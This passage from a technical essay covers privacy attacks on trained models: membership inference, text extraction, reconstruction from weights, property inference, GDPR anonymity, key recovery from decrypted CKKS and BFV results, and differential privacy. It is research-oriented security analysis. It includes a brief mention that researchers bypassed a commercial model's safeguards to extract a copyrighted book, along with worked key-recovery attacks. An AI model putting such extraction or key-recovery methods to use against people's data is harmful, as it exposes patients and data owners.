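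When a model went through its training text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the data raised the AUC of a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for private datasets, which trainers go through many times because they tend to be small.

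In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, a model the Allen Institute for AI had already released. Because the institute publishes the training data and the seed that fixes their order, the researchers could repeat the last 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of training with one change. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss, to the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data without these documents.

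With this nearly perfect comparison model, which no real attacker would have, the AUC was 0.767 for documents the target model had trained on once. At 1% false positives, the attack identified only 3.8% of the members. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. The AUC fell slightly, to 0.745, with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, and to 0.603 with an earlier published version of the same model. Without any comparison model, no method exceeded 0.566.

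Short, formulaic texts were more exposed. When the attacker set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the share it caught rose to 52% for posts from a question-and-answer website, compared with 5.5% for scientific papers. Records in a clinic's database are also short and formulaic, but nobody has shown that the result applies to them.

Groups of documents were much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC rose to 0.99. The attacker needs suitable documents for comparison, though, because training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting papers it hadn't trained on. This general improvement (0.042 per token in log-probability) was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper (0.023). An attacker who ignored it would conclude that the model had trained on a certain physics paper when it had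 only learned from similar ones.

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some papers several times. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack detected 6% of the papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough, since each comes from only about 100 pairs. They suggest that a patient with many nearly identical entries in a clinic's files is easier to detect than one who visited once.

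Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can leave stronger traces. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers a model that controls a robot. The AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning on a set of demonstrations, rose to 0.80 after 1,000 steps, and settled at about 0.92 after 5,000. Over the later steps, the robot's success rate also rose from 60% to about 70%, so stopping early would protect the demonstrations but leave the robot less capable. The evidence is less clear for text. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), standard attacks on a fine-tuned language model scored only around 0.58.

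### Getting the text back

A language model can also repeat passages of its training data. To test for this, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage and measures how likely the model is to complete it word for word.

Hayes and colleagues examined how hard it would be to extract the 1,000 texts that LiRA had marked most confidently as members of the training set, 713 of which were members. None of the 713 was practical to extract. For the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the right continuation once. So an attacker may be able to tell that a text was in the training set without being able to make the model produce it.

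At the other extreme, some models have memorised famous books. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) showed that Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., January 2026) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, output nearly 96% of a book almost verbatim after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1, another commercial model, stopped after about 4%.

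Popular novels appear on the web in many copies and quotations, and earlier studies had found that models are much more likely to repeat text that is duplicated in their training data. A patient's letter that occurs once in a huge collection is closer to Hayes and colleagues' texts. If the letter is instead in a small dataset that a company uses for twenty passes of fine-tuning, the case lies somewhere between the two, and neither result settles it.

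Further training on other data doesn't reliably remove the traces. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through the institute's full assistant training, 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained.

### Do the weights or earlier versions help?

LiRA needs only the model's answers, so it would work equally well for a customer who can query the model but never receives θ. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that having θ wouldn't help such an attacker, because the best possible attack depends only on the loss. Their proof assumes that the training loss at a particular θ determines the probability that training ends there.

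Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with its sizeable steps, doesn't behave like that. They derive an attack that uses the parameters θ to estimate how far and in which direction a record would have pulled them. On shopping records, at a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified 7.5% of the members and LiRA identified 1.0%. On two image datasets, the two attacks had similar results. The new attack needs no comparison models, but the attacker has to know every other record in the training set, and performance drops severely without that knowledge. They tested it only on very small networks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still rates attacks that only query the model nearly as effective as those that use its weights.

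Earlier versions of the model are more useful. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents on 24 versions saved during training. A document's effect rose sharply soon after the model trained on it, then faded as the model trained on other data. By the end, documents from the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Anyone with only the final model can measure only what remains, whereas the company in Heda can measure the peak.

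When training repeats the same records, the fading of their trace in the model is harder to see because each pass renews it. This probably explains why *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) describes intermediate models as leaking increasingly towards the end of training.

Earlier versions of a model also show which records are merely easy to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) uses a record's loss after each training pass as evidence, since two records with the same final loss may have reached it differently. The attacker in that paper has only the finished model, and imitates its history by training a copy on its answers. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses an early version to measure how the model treats similar records before it starts to memorise,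 then tests the record itself on the final version. The paper recommends this for internal audits because outsiders rarely have the early versions, but a company that receives every θ has them all.

### Rebuilding records from the weights

Some attacks need no candidate record at all. They rely on a property of classifiers that have trained until they fit all their data. For a linear classifier that separates ill from healthy patients by the widest possible margin, θ is a weighted sum of the records that lie exactly on the margin. Many neural networks come to satisfy a similar set of equations if training goes on long enough:

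θ = Σ λᵢ ∇[yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ)]

yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every record

λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) = 1

Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the network's output for record xᵢ, positive for ill and negative for healthy. The label yᵢ is 1 or −1, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to increase the output fastest. The conditions on θ are called the KKT conditions. They hold for ReLU networks that meet some technical requirements, once the weights are rescaled so that the smallest yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) is 1. Only the records on the margin, where yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) equals 1, contribute to θ, so only they are at risk.

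The attacker knows θ and the formula for Φ but not the records, labels or λs. As in the attacks on gradients, the search starts from random guesses and adjusts them until the sum comes close to θ. *ImpMIA* (2025) credits Haim and colleagues with recovering dozens of training pictures almost pixel for pixel in this way in 2022, but adds that all such attacks have worked only with simple networks and at most a few thousand training examples. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that attackers can recover more records from models trained on fewer, and *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) finds that reconstructions of 100 records improve as the network gets wider. A model trained on a few hundred patients therefore falls within the range where these attacks have worked, although most published successes are with pictures.

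Records that reproduce θ aren't necessarily the training records, as a linear classifier without a constant term shows. Training on an ill patient with measurements (0.7, 0.4) and a healthy one with (0.2, 0.5) gives θ = (3.33, −3.33). So does training on an ill patient with (0.9, 0.6) and a healthy one with (0.1, 0.4). A wide network provides many more equations, because every neuron has its own weighted sum, but *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the ambiguity remains.

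The proof splits one true record into two false ones, moved in opposite directions. As long as the same neurons stay active and the classification doesn't change, the λs can be chosen so that the two shifts cancel and the sum still equals θ. Suppose no patient in the training set had a transplant, so this feature is always zero. In the proof's two-layer networks, the false records can then have transplant values of 5 and −5, or 5,000 and −5,000, and the equations still hold. Without prior knowledge of the data, the attacker can't tell which solution is real.

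Refael and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Reconstructions were further from the true records when the attacker knew less about the range of the data. Contrary to the earlier view, networks that satisfied the equations more closely were also harder to attack.

The proof does little to protect the clinics, however. The company knows that measurements lie between 0 and 1 and that a patient can't have had a negative number of transplants, so it can discard impossible solutions. It may also have a list of possible patients, in which case it doesn't need to search for solutions. *ImpMIA* checks which candidates in a given pool fit the equations best, which turns the reconstruction attack into a membership test.

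### When the attacker knows all the other records

The most favourable case for an attacker is to know every training record but one. In linear regression, training to the end makes the errors balance, so that over all patients

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·θ) xᵢ = 0

Suppose a model has trained on 101 patients and the company knows the records of 100 of them. The final θ is (0.5, 0.5059). The company adds up the 100 known terms and gets (−0.177, −0.236), so the missing patient's term must be (0.177, 0.236) to bring the sum to zero. Both entries are positive, so the patient is ill. As with a single update, two records fit, the correct (0.6, 0.8) and an incorrect one at about (0.25, 0.34). A constant term in the model would show which is correct, as the appended 1 did in Heda's support vector machine.

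Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied this attacker in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022). Neural networks seldom reach an exact balance, so for those models they trained a second network to guess the missing record from the weights, using many comparison models as examples.

Few real attackers know this much, though a clinic that supplied all but one of the records would. Security researchers use this case as a worst-case benchmark because a safeguard that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones.

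### What changes between two releases

An attacker who has two versions of the model can do nearly the same calculation without knowing anyone's record. Suppose the company received a model with θ = (0.5, 0.5), trained on the first 100 patients. Then the 101st patient joined, the clinics retrained, and the company received θ′ = (0.5, 0.5059).

The change is (0, 0.0059), which looks nothing like the patient. But both versions satisfy the balance equation, one for 100 patients and the other for 101, and subtracting one from the other gives

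A(θ′ − θ) = (y − x·θ′) x

Here x and y belong to the new patient. A is a small table of sums over the first 100 patients, with the squares of each measurement on the diagonal and the products of the two measurements elsewhere. Let the squares add up to 40 for each measurement and the products to 30. Then the left side is

40 × 0 + 30 × 0.0059 = 0.177

30 × 0 + 40 × 0.0059 = 0.236

This is the same result as before, so the company is left with the same two candidates. It needs A, but it can estimate A from public statistics because A describes only the general pattern of age and weight. If it guessed 41, 29 and 39 instead of 40, 30 and 40, the ratio of the measurements would be 0.74 instead of 0.75.

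Neither version reveals this alone, since each contains two numbers computed from the data of a hundred or more people. A valid simulation proof for each run doesn't prevent the leak, as with the two rounds of average salaries.

The calculation gets harder as more patients join between releases, because the right side becomes a sum over all the new patients. It also gets harder as the total number of patients grows. With 10,000 patients instead of 100, the change in θ would be about a hundredth of the size, and rounding to three decimals would hide it.

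Deleting a record can expose it, just as adding one can. If a patient withdraws consent and the clinics retrain without the record, anyone who kept the old model can subtract the new one from it, and the difference exposes that patient's data.

For larger models, *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) runs an attack such as LiRA on the old and new versions and combines the two scores, which helps the attacker better identify the records added between versions. When someone fine-tunes a public model on private data, the attacker can also get the starting weights. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack by Loo and colleagues that reconstructs records using the weights from both the start and the end of training.

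### Facts about a whole clinic

When two clinics train a model together, one may try property inference on the other's patients. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) tests how well this works under ideal multiparty computation, where a trusted third party does the training. The curious partner can query the model but cannot see θ.

The partner first builds many training sets, half with one mix of people and half with another, for example one-third women and two-thirds women. It adds its own records to each set and trains 100 comparison models. It then runs up to 1,000 test records through every model and trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart by their outputs. Finally, it applies this classifier to the real joint model's outputs.

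Zhang and colleagues' attack inferred how a partner's data was split, with accuracy ranging from 61% for the gender split in hospital records to 98% for the split between high and low incomes in US census records. Guessing would be right half the time. Deleting the sensitive column before training barely helped in most cases, and accuracy was still between 59% and 96%, because other columns carry the same information. Income, for example, depends on occupation and working hours.

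In these tests, the attacker only had to tell which of two quite different mixes was the true one, and had thousands of similar records to practise on. Zhang and colleagues also ran finer-grained tests and found that the attack could track how the mix changed when a model was updated. A partner who joins an existing group reveals more than the existing members do, because those members can compare the model before and after the partner joins.

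No stronger protocol would stop this, because access to the joint model is the output that both clinics agreed to.

Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, propose that a customer or regulator openly inspect a model's weights to check that its training data had the promised mix, for instance of men and women. They found the check too unreliable to use alone, so they use cryptographic proof in doubtful cases.

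### When the law treats a model as anonymous

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If θ counts as personal data, the company needs a legal basis for holding it, and patients may have rights over it. National regulators had disagreed on whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't, even if it can produce some.

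The European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, took a different line in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model qualifies as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data went into it: that somebody extracts personal data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both risks cover all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

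The Board lists membership inference, reconstruction and repetition of training text among the attacks developers should test. Because the test protects every person, low average attack performance isn't enough. An attack with an AUC of 0.55 could still identify a few patients with near certainty, so the share of members it catches with very few false positives is better evidence. Property inference matters less here because it doesn't identify anyone.

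The phrase "reasonably likely" leaves room for argument about the attacks in this section. An attacker is unlikely to know 100 of 101 records, but a company that keeps the previous release is a likely attacker. The Board also expects stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that a few employees use internally.

The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and the law it interprets has been changing. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. Under such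 a rule, the same θ could be anonymous for a company that has nothing to compare it with and personal data for a clinic that can test its own patients against it.

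## When decrypted results expose the encryption key

The attacks so far reveal information only about the records used to compute θ. With some encryption schemes, a decrypted θ can also reveal the secret key. Anyone who recovers the key can decrypt every record encrypted under it, including records never used in training.

### What the standard definition leaves out

Cryptographers usually test a public-key scheme with a game called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker gets the public key and picks two messages, x₀ and x₁. A challenger picks one at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. The scheme is IND-CPA secure if no efficient attacker beats random guessing by more than a negligible amount. This is equivalent to semantic security, which deterministic schemes like Cloud-RSA lack.

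The attacker in this game never sees a decrypted result, but in outsourced training somebody always does. For years this omission looked harmless. If an attacker knows that a clinic encrypted 3 and 7 and that the cloud added them, the attacker learns nothing new from seeing the decrypted sum, 10. This argument works as long as decryption returns 10, except with negligible probability.

### The error in the answer

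Most fully homomorphic schemes hide a message behind a small random error. In a simplified version, the secret key s is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message m, the program picks a random list a and a small error e, and computes

b = a·s + m + e (mod q)

The ciphertext consists of a and b. Whoever knows s can subtract a·s from b to get m + e. For anyone else, each ciphertext gives only an approximate equation for s, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve thousands of approximate equations in thousands of unknowns. Cryptographers call this the learning with errors problem.

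Exact schemes then remove the error. If errors always stay below 5, the program can multiply every message by 10 before encrypting it. A message of 3 becomes 30, the raw decryption might be 32, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 gives back 3. CKKS, named after its four inventors' initials, skips this correction and returns m + e, because the inventors reasoned that real measurements contain small errors anyway. Skipping the correction makes long computations much faster, so CKKS is popular for machine learning on encrypted data.

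In *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, Li and Micciancio (2021) showed that decrypted results also reveal the key. For example, suppose q = 101, the key is s = (12, 7), and the attacker sees two ciphertexts with their decrypted results.

| a | Message m | Error e | b | Decrypted result m + e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 40 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| (4, 9) | 20 | −1 | 29 | 19 |

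The attacker subtracts each result from b. Modulo 101, 12 − 42 is 71 and 29 − 19 is 10, so

3s₁ + 5s₂ = 71 (mod 101)

4s₁ + 9s₂ = 10 (mod 101)

Multiplying the first equation by 4 and the second by 3, then subtracting, gives 7s₂ = 49, so s₂ is 7 and s₁ is 12. The attacker didn't need to know the messages or the errors. If decryption had returned exactly 40 and 20, the right-hand sides would have been 73 and 9, each slightly wrong. With two unknowns, the attacker could still try a few small corrections, but with thousands, finding the key becomes the learning with errors problem again.

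A real CKKS key may have 65,536 entries. But the scheme arranges its numbers as polynomials, and with the usual choice of q, a single ciphertext and its decrypted value almost always supply all the equations at once. CKKS converts the raw result to ordinary decimals before releasing it, so the attacker has to convert it back, which works if the rounding errors stay below half a unit.

Li and Micciancio attacked the main open-source libraries of the time: HEAAN, Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib and PALISADE. They had each library compute the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers. They also had it compute polynomial approximations of the exponential function and the logistic function, which logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. They ran each setting 100 times, and in most settings they recovered the key every time, within a minute per run, although the nominal security was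 well above 256 bits.

The attack failed at extreme settings, where the encrypted numbers were very large. Li and Micciancio describe a second attack for those cases that takes polynomial time in theory, but the dimensions were too large for existing software to run it. Longer computations offered no significant protection, and more accurate libraries were easier to attack. The attack failed more often against the RNS-HEAAN library because it lost a few digits in a number conversion.

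The libraries had implemented CKKS faithfully, and CKKS does satisfy IND-CPA. The definition simply doesn't cover an attacker who sees results.

### Who is exposed

The attacker needs a ciphertext and its decrypted value. A single owner who decrypts θ and keeps it private is safe, because the cloud holds the ciphertexts but never sees the decrypted values. If the owner later publishes θ at full precision, the cloud can match it with the encrypted θ it computed earlier and recover the key. If the cloud still stores the owner's encrypted records, it can then decrypt them.

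The company in the clinic example could use the same attack if it trained on CKKS ciphertexts and the clinics decrypted the model for it. In Heda, the company holds the clinics' ciphertexts but can't use this attack because Paillier decrypts exactly.

Data owners who share a key are exposed to each other. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes data providers who encrypt under a common public key and each receive the joint model. One of them may be able to recover the secret key from the model and decrypt everyone else's data. Li and Micciancio give the example of a service that computes statistics on several hospitals' encrypted records for an investigator. Even if the service checks that no answer contains sensitive information about a patient, the error in one answer could reveal the key to every participating hospital's database.

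A simulation proof that treats decryption as exact misses this exposure of the key. The protocol delivers θ + e, the model parameters plus a decryption error, and a simulator that receives only θ can't work out the e that fits the ciphertexts in the view.

### A definition that includes the results

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger game, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The attacker submits as many pairs of messages as it likes, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second message of every pair. The attacker can have any supported computation carried out on the ciphertexts. It can also ask for a decrypted result, provided that the exact computation would give the same answer on the first messages as on the second. Without this condition, the attacker could win by reading the answer.

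The attacker in the IND-CPA-D game can't submit ciphertexts of its own making, so the game describes somebody who watches an honest system and may choose its inputs and computations, but doesn't tamper with messages. An exact scheme that satisfies IND-CPA also satisfies IND-CPA-D, because the attacker already knows every decryption result it is allowed to request. CKKS as published satisfies IND-CPA but not IND-CPA-D.

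Security can also depend on the number of decrypted results. For any fixed number of results, two or more, Li and Micciancio constructed an artificial scheme that stays secure up to that number and breaks with one more. Its decryptions reveal shares of the key, and the attacker needs all the shares.

### Drowning the error in noise

One repair is to add random noise to a result before releasing it, but an attacker who can get the same ciphertext decrypted many times can average the noise away. Li and Micciancio therefore also suggested computing the noise from the ciphertext, so that repeated requests return the same number, or rounding the result until the error disappears. They warned the library developers in October 2020. Before publishing, they confirmed that new versions of HElib and PALISADE resisted their attack, though nobody had proved those versions secure.

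*Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) gives a security proof for noise flooding, which adds noise so much wider than the encryption error that the released number would be almost as likely without the error. In the toy example, the true value was 40 and the error was 2. With a larger q and noise of typical size 1,000, the owner might release 1,042 or −731, and neither tells the attacker much about the error. The proof uses tools from differential privacy, but the noise hides the encryption error and not the patients, so the company can still study whatever digits of θ the noise leaves intact.

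For CKKS, the proof asks for noise with a standard deviation of

8 · √(kn) · 2^(κ/2) × the largest possible error

Here k is the number of decrypted results, n is the dimension of the scheme and κ is the security level in bits. With κ = 128, n = 65,536 and k = 1, the factor in front is 2⁷⁵. The result loses one binary digit each time the noise doubles, so it loses 75 binary digits, or more than 22 decimal digits. Li and colleagues accept a slightly weaker standard, which keeps 128-bit security against attacks that rely on heavy computation and limits even an attacker with unlimited computing power to an advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁴. That reduces the loss to about 45 binary digits.

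They also proved that adding enough noise for κ-bit security means losing at least about κ/4 digits, compared with κ/2 in their construction. The owner can't safely save digits by measuring the error in each ciphertext and fitting the noise to it, because the error depends on the encrypted numbers and the key. Li and colleagues found attacks on this approach.

According to *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, by Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, provable flooding with reasonable parameters leaves room for only 8 or 16 bits in the result. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, which may be enough for a model's parameters, but 8 bits can represent only 256.

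A demander who sees θ after every step gets many results, and the noise has to grow with their number, k. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the required noise grows with the square root of k, even if the attacker chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. For 100 results, the noise has to be 10 times as wide as for one, which takes about 3.3 extra bits. A cruder argument would require noise 100 times as wide, or about 6.6 extra bits. The theorem covers the general method and assumes that decryption errors never exceed their bound, so it doesn't certify a particular CKKS installation.

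### When the attacker adds a ciphertext to itself

The proof requires noise scaled to the largest possible error, which is usually far larger than the typical error. OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, used the proof's noise formula but recommended estimating the error from test runs. In 2024, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* that estimating the error this way makes key recovery possible again.

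Independent errors partly cancel, so adding a million separate ciphertexts makes the typical error about 1,000 times larger, whereas adding one ciphertext to itself a million times makes its error exactly a million times larger. Suppose the typical error is 3 and the error in the attacker's ciphertext is 2. An estimate that assumes independence puts the total error at about 3,000, so the owner might add noise with a typical size 30 times that, or 90,000. If the noise drawn is 60,000, the released error is 2,000,000 + 60,000. The attacker divides this by a million to get 2.06 and rounds to 2. Knowing the error again gives the attacker an exact equation for the key.

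Guo and colleagues needed to add together 2⁵⁷ copies of a ciphertext to attack OpenFHE with its real settings, which takes only 57 doublings. Preparing the ciphertext took under three seconds, and recovering the key took about a minute. The attack worked in all 100 trials, using one decrypted result each time. They had to build the library with 128-bit arithmetic to hold such large numbers. In a variation, the owner estimated the error for 15 additions and the attacker carried out 2⁴⁵.

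HElib withstood this attack because it tracks the worst-case error by default, but its documentation suggests a function for lowering the estimate, which could make it vulnerable to the same attack. Guo and colleagues also found that computing the noise from the ciphertext doesn't stop an attacker from averaging it out. The attacker can request decryptions of twice the ciphertext, three times the ciphertext, and so on, and get fresh noise each time. Against HElib's worst-case estimates, this would take millions of decrypted results.

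Whether an attacker could do this in practice depends on who decides what the cloud computes. A cloud that runs an agreed training program and only studies the messages has no opportunity to double a ciphertext 57 times, but a company that writes the program might. Bergamaschi and colleagues analyse the first case, in which every result comes from fresh, independent ciphertexts that nobody uses again. Average-case estimates are then accurate, and the owner can choose between more noise, fewer results per key and a somewhat lower security level. At the low end, adding noise as large as the existing error loses only one binary digit of precision. Training with θ released at every step doesn't fit these conditions, because each θ depends on records and parameters that went into earlier ones.

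### Exact schemes that sometimes fail

OpenFHE's notice told users that exact schemes were safe, as Li and Micciancio had concluded. *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Cheon, Choe and colleagues, 2024) showed that this holds only if decryption errors are negligibly rare. Fast implementations don't guarantee that, since they too choose parameters by assuming errors are independent.

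The same attack works against exact schemes. In the earlier example, the program multiplied messages by 10 and rounded away errors below 5. An attacker encrypts 0, with an error of 2, and has the cloud add ten copies of the ciphertext together. The total error is now 20, so the result decodes as 2, the original error, instead of 0. Cheon and colleagues recovered keys in this way from OpenFHE's default implementation of BFV, one of the main exact schemes.

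Cheon and colleagues attacked another family of schemes, which regularly refresh their ciphertexts to reduce the error, by exploiting the occasional refresh that fails. In TFHE-rs, a library that implements such a scheme, the default failure rate was about one in a trillion, so an attacker would need about 300 years on a single processor thread to see one failure. Cheon and colleagues simulated the failures and found that 256 were enough to recover the key. They also ran the complete attack on a version whose settings they had changed so that it failed about 1% of the time.

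This problem arises in federated learning whenever owners train with homomorphic encryption and see the average of their updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) applies IND-CPA-D to that case, assuming an attacker who knows every update and sees the decrypted average.

### Getting by with less noise

Newer proofs considerably reduce the precision that must be given up for security in some cases. After a multiplication, CKKS usually rescales the result to keep the numbers manageable, which introduces a rounding error that often outweighs all the others. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) treats that error as a hint about the key and proves that recovering the key from such hints remains hard. In many practical settings where rounding dominates, giving up as few as two extra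 binary digits of precision is enough to prevent key recovery at a high security level. The paper also gives a way to add noise that doesn't have to grow with the number of results. The two-digit figure applies only to key recovery, a weaker standard than IND-CPA-D because an attacker might learn something about the messages without finding the key.

Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) showed a limit on what such repairs can achieve. In *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, they proved that no scheme can reach IND-CPA-D if adding two messages amounts to a linear operation on their ciphertexts. The result covers the basic versions of CKKS, BFV, BGV and TFHE when users can add ciphertexts without refreshing them immediately afterwards. It doesn't contradict the proofs for noise flooding, which cover a modified scheme that tracks worst-case errors and releases a limited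 number of results. They also recovered the full key of DE-CKKS, a variant that OpenFHE supports, within hours on an ordinary laptop.

Systems for encrypted learning still often use less noise than the proofs require. *HE-OFT*, in which owners jointly decrypt CKKS results, adds noise at eight times the level in a fresh encryption, the value its library uses in its own tests. The paper acknowledges that adding as much noise as the proofs require would probably reduce precision. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) runs its demonstrations in OpenFHE's default mode and claims no IND-CPA-D security for them. For deployments that release decrypted results to somebody who also sees the ciphertexts, it recommends noise flooding, set for the exact computation and the number of results released.

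## Differential privacy as a limit on what the output reveals

The noise that hides the encryption key may still not protect the patients' privacy. To limit what θ reveals about them, the clinics need a guarantee on θ itself. Semantic security, applied to θ instead of a ciphertext, looks like a natural model for such a guarantee.

### Why the standard for ciphertexts fails for outputs

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed much the same goal for published statistics. His goal was that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

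They give the example of a database that publishes the average height of women of different nationalities. Somebody tells an attacker that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. On its own this remark reveals little about Gross, but combined with the published average it reveals her exact height. This works even if the database contains no record of Gross.

The proof constructs a remark of this kind for any useful output. Suppose a patient's secret is the number 42 and the second parameter of the clinics' model will be 0.511. Someone who knows both numbers adds the parameter's last two digits, 11, to the secret modulo 100 and tells the company the sum, 53. If the company can't predict those digits, they act as the key to a cipher with perfect secrecy, and 53 is consistent with every secret from 0 to 99, just as a single secret share is. Once the company receives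 θ, it subtracts 11 and has the secret.

Real outputs are not uniformly random, so Dwork and Naor use an extractor, a function that condenses a hard-to-guess value into a shorter, almost uniformly random one. Noise in the output doesn't make Dalenius's goal achievable, because a "fuzzy" extractor produces the same key from two noisy versions that are close enough. An attacker with both the remark and the output then finds the secret almost every time, while someone with only the remark does barely better than someone with neither.

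Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but semantic security has to hold whatever the attacker already knows, so one such attacker is enough to break it. Encryption can meet this standard because only the recipient has the key, so a message can be useful to the recipient and worthless to an eavesdropper. This separation isn't possible for θ, because the company that receives it is both recipient and eavesdropper.

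The simulation definition avoids the problem by giving the simulator the output. Dwork and Naor wanted to know which outputs are safe to release. In the height example, Gross would have been exposed whether or not she was in the database, so she couldn't have protected herself by staying out. This suggests that a data owner can reasonably ask only that taking part make little difference to what the output reveals about them.

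### Comparing runs with and without one record

Differential privacy turns this into a definition. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Either dataset can be D, so the inequality holds in both directions. If δ is zero and ε is 1, adding or removing a patient's record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.72. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes the full record of one random patient out of 1,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001.

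For example, a clinic may want to publish how many of its patients are ill. The true count is 101, but it would be 100 without a certain patient. The clinic adds random noise whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every unit of distance from zero. Any number it might publish is then at most e times as likely under one count as under the other, which gives ε = 1 with δ = 0.

A simulation proof compares a real protocol with an ideal one on the same data, while differential privacy compares the outputs of one algorithm on two datasets that differ in one party's data. A protocol that reveals only an exact sum can meet the simulation definition, but it is not differentially private. If three parties hold 3, 2 and 5, the sum is 10 with probability 1, and without the third party it is 10 with probability 0, so no ε satisfies the inequality unless δ is 1. Conversely, a differentially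 private algorithm may run on a computer whose operator can read every record, because the definition covers only what the algorithm releases.

Simulation also requires the two distributions to be practically indistinguishable, while differential privacy lets probabilities differ by a factor of up to e^ε. A model needs this tolerance to learn from its data. If changing one record could make only a negligible difference, we could replace every record in the dataset, one at a time, and the distribution of θ would hardly change.

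Nothing the company later does with θ can weaken the guarantee, so it also covers the case in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), where users query a language model after training. The privacy losses of separate releases at most add up, so two models with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. This bound covers the 101st patient, whose record the company recovered by subtracting one version of θ from the next. For a group of c records, the factor e^ε grows to e^(cε) when δ is zero.

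The company may still conclude that a heavy seventy-year-old is at risk, and an insurer may act on that conclusion. Dwork and Naor accept such harms. Differential privacy only guarantees that a person's own record had little effect on the conclusion.

### What a given ε allows an attacker

In the previous example of a membership test, a likelihood ratio of 6.6 raised the company's certainty that a patient had taken part from 50% to 87%. Differential privacy with δ = 0 caps this ratio at e^ε, whatever the company does with θ. From even odds, its certainty can reach at most

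e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The definition also limits how many members an attacker can catch. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker says "member". The probability of S without the patient's record is the false-positive rate, and its probability with the record is the true-positive rate, so

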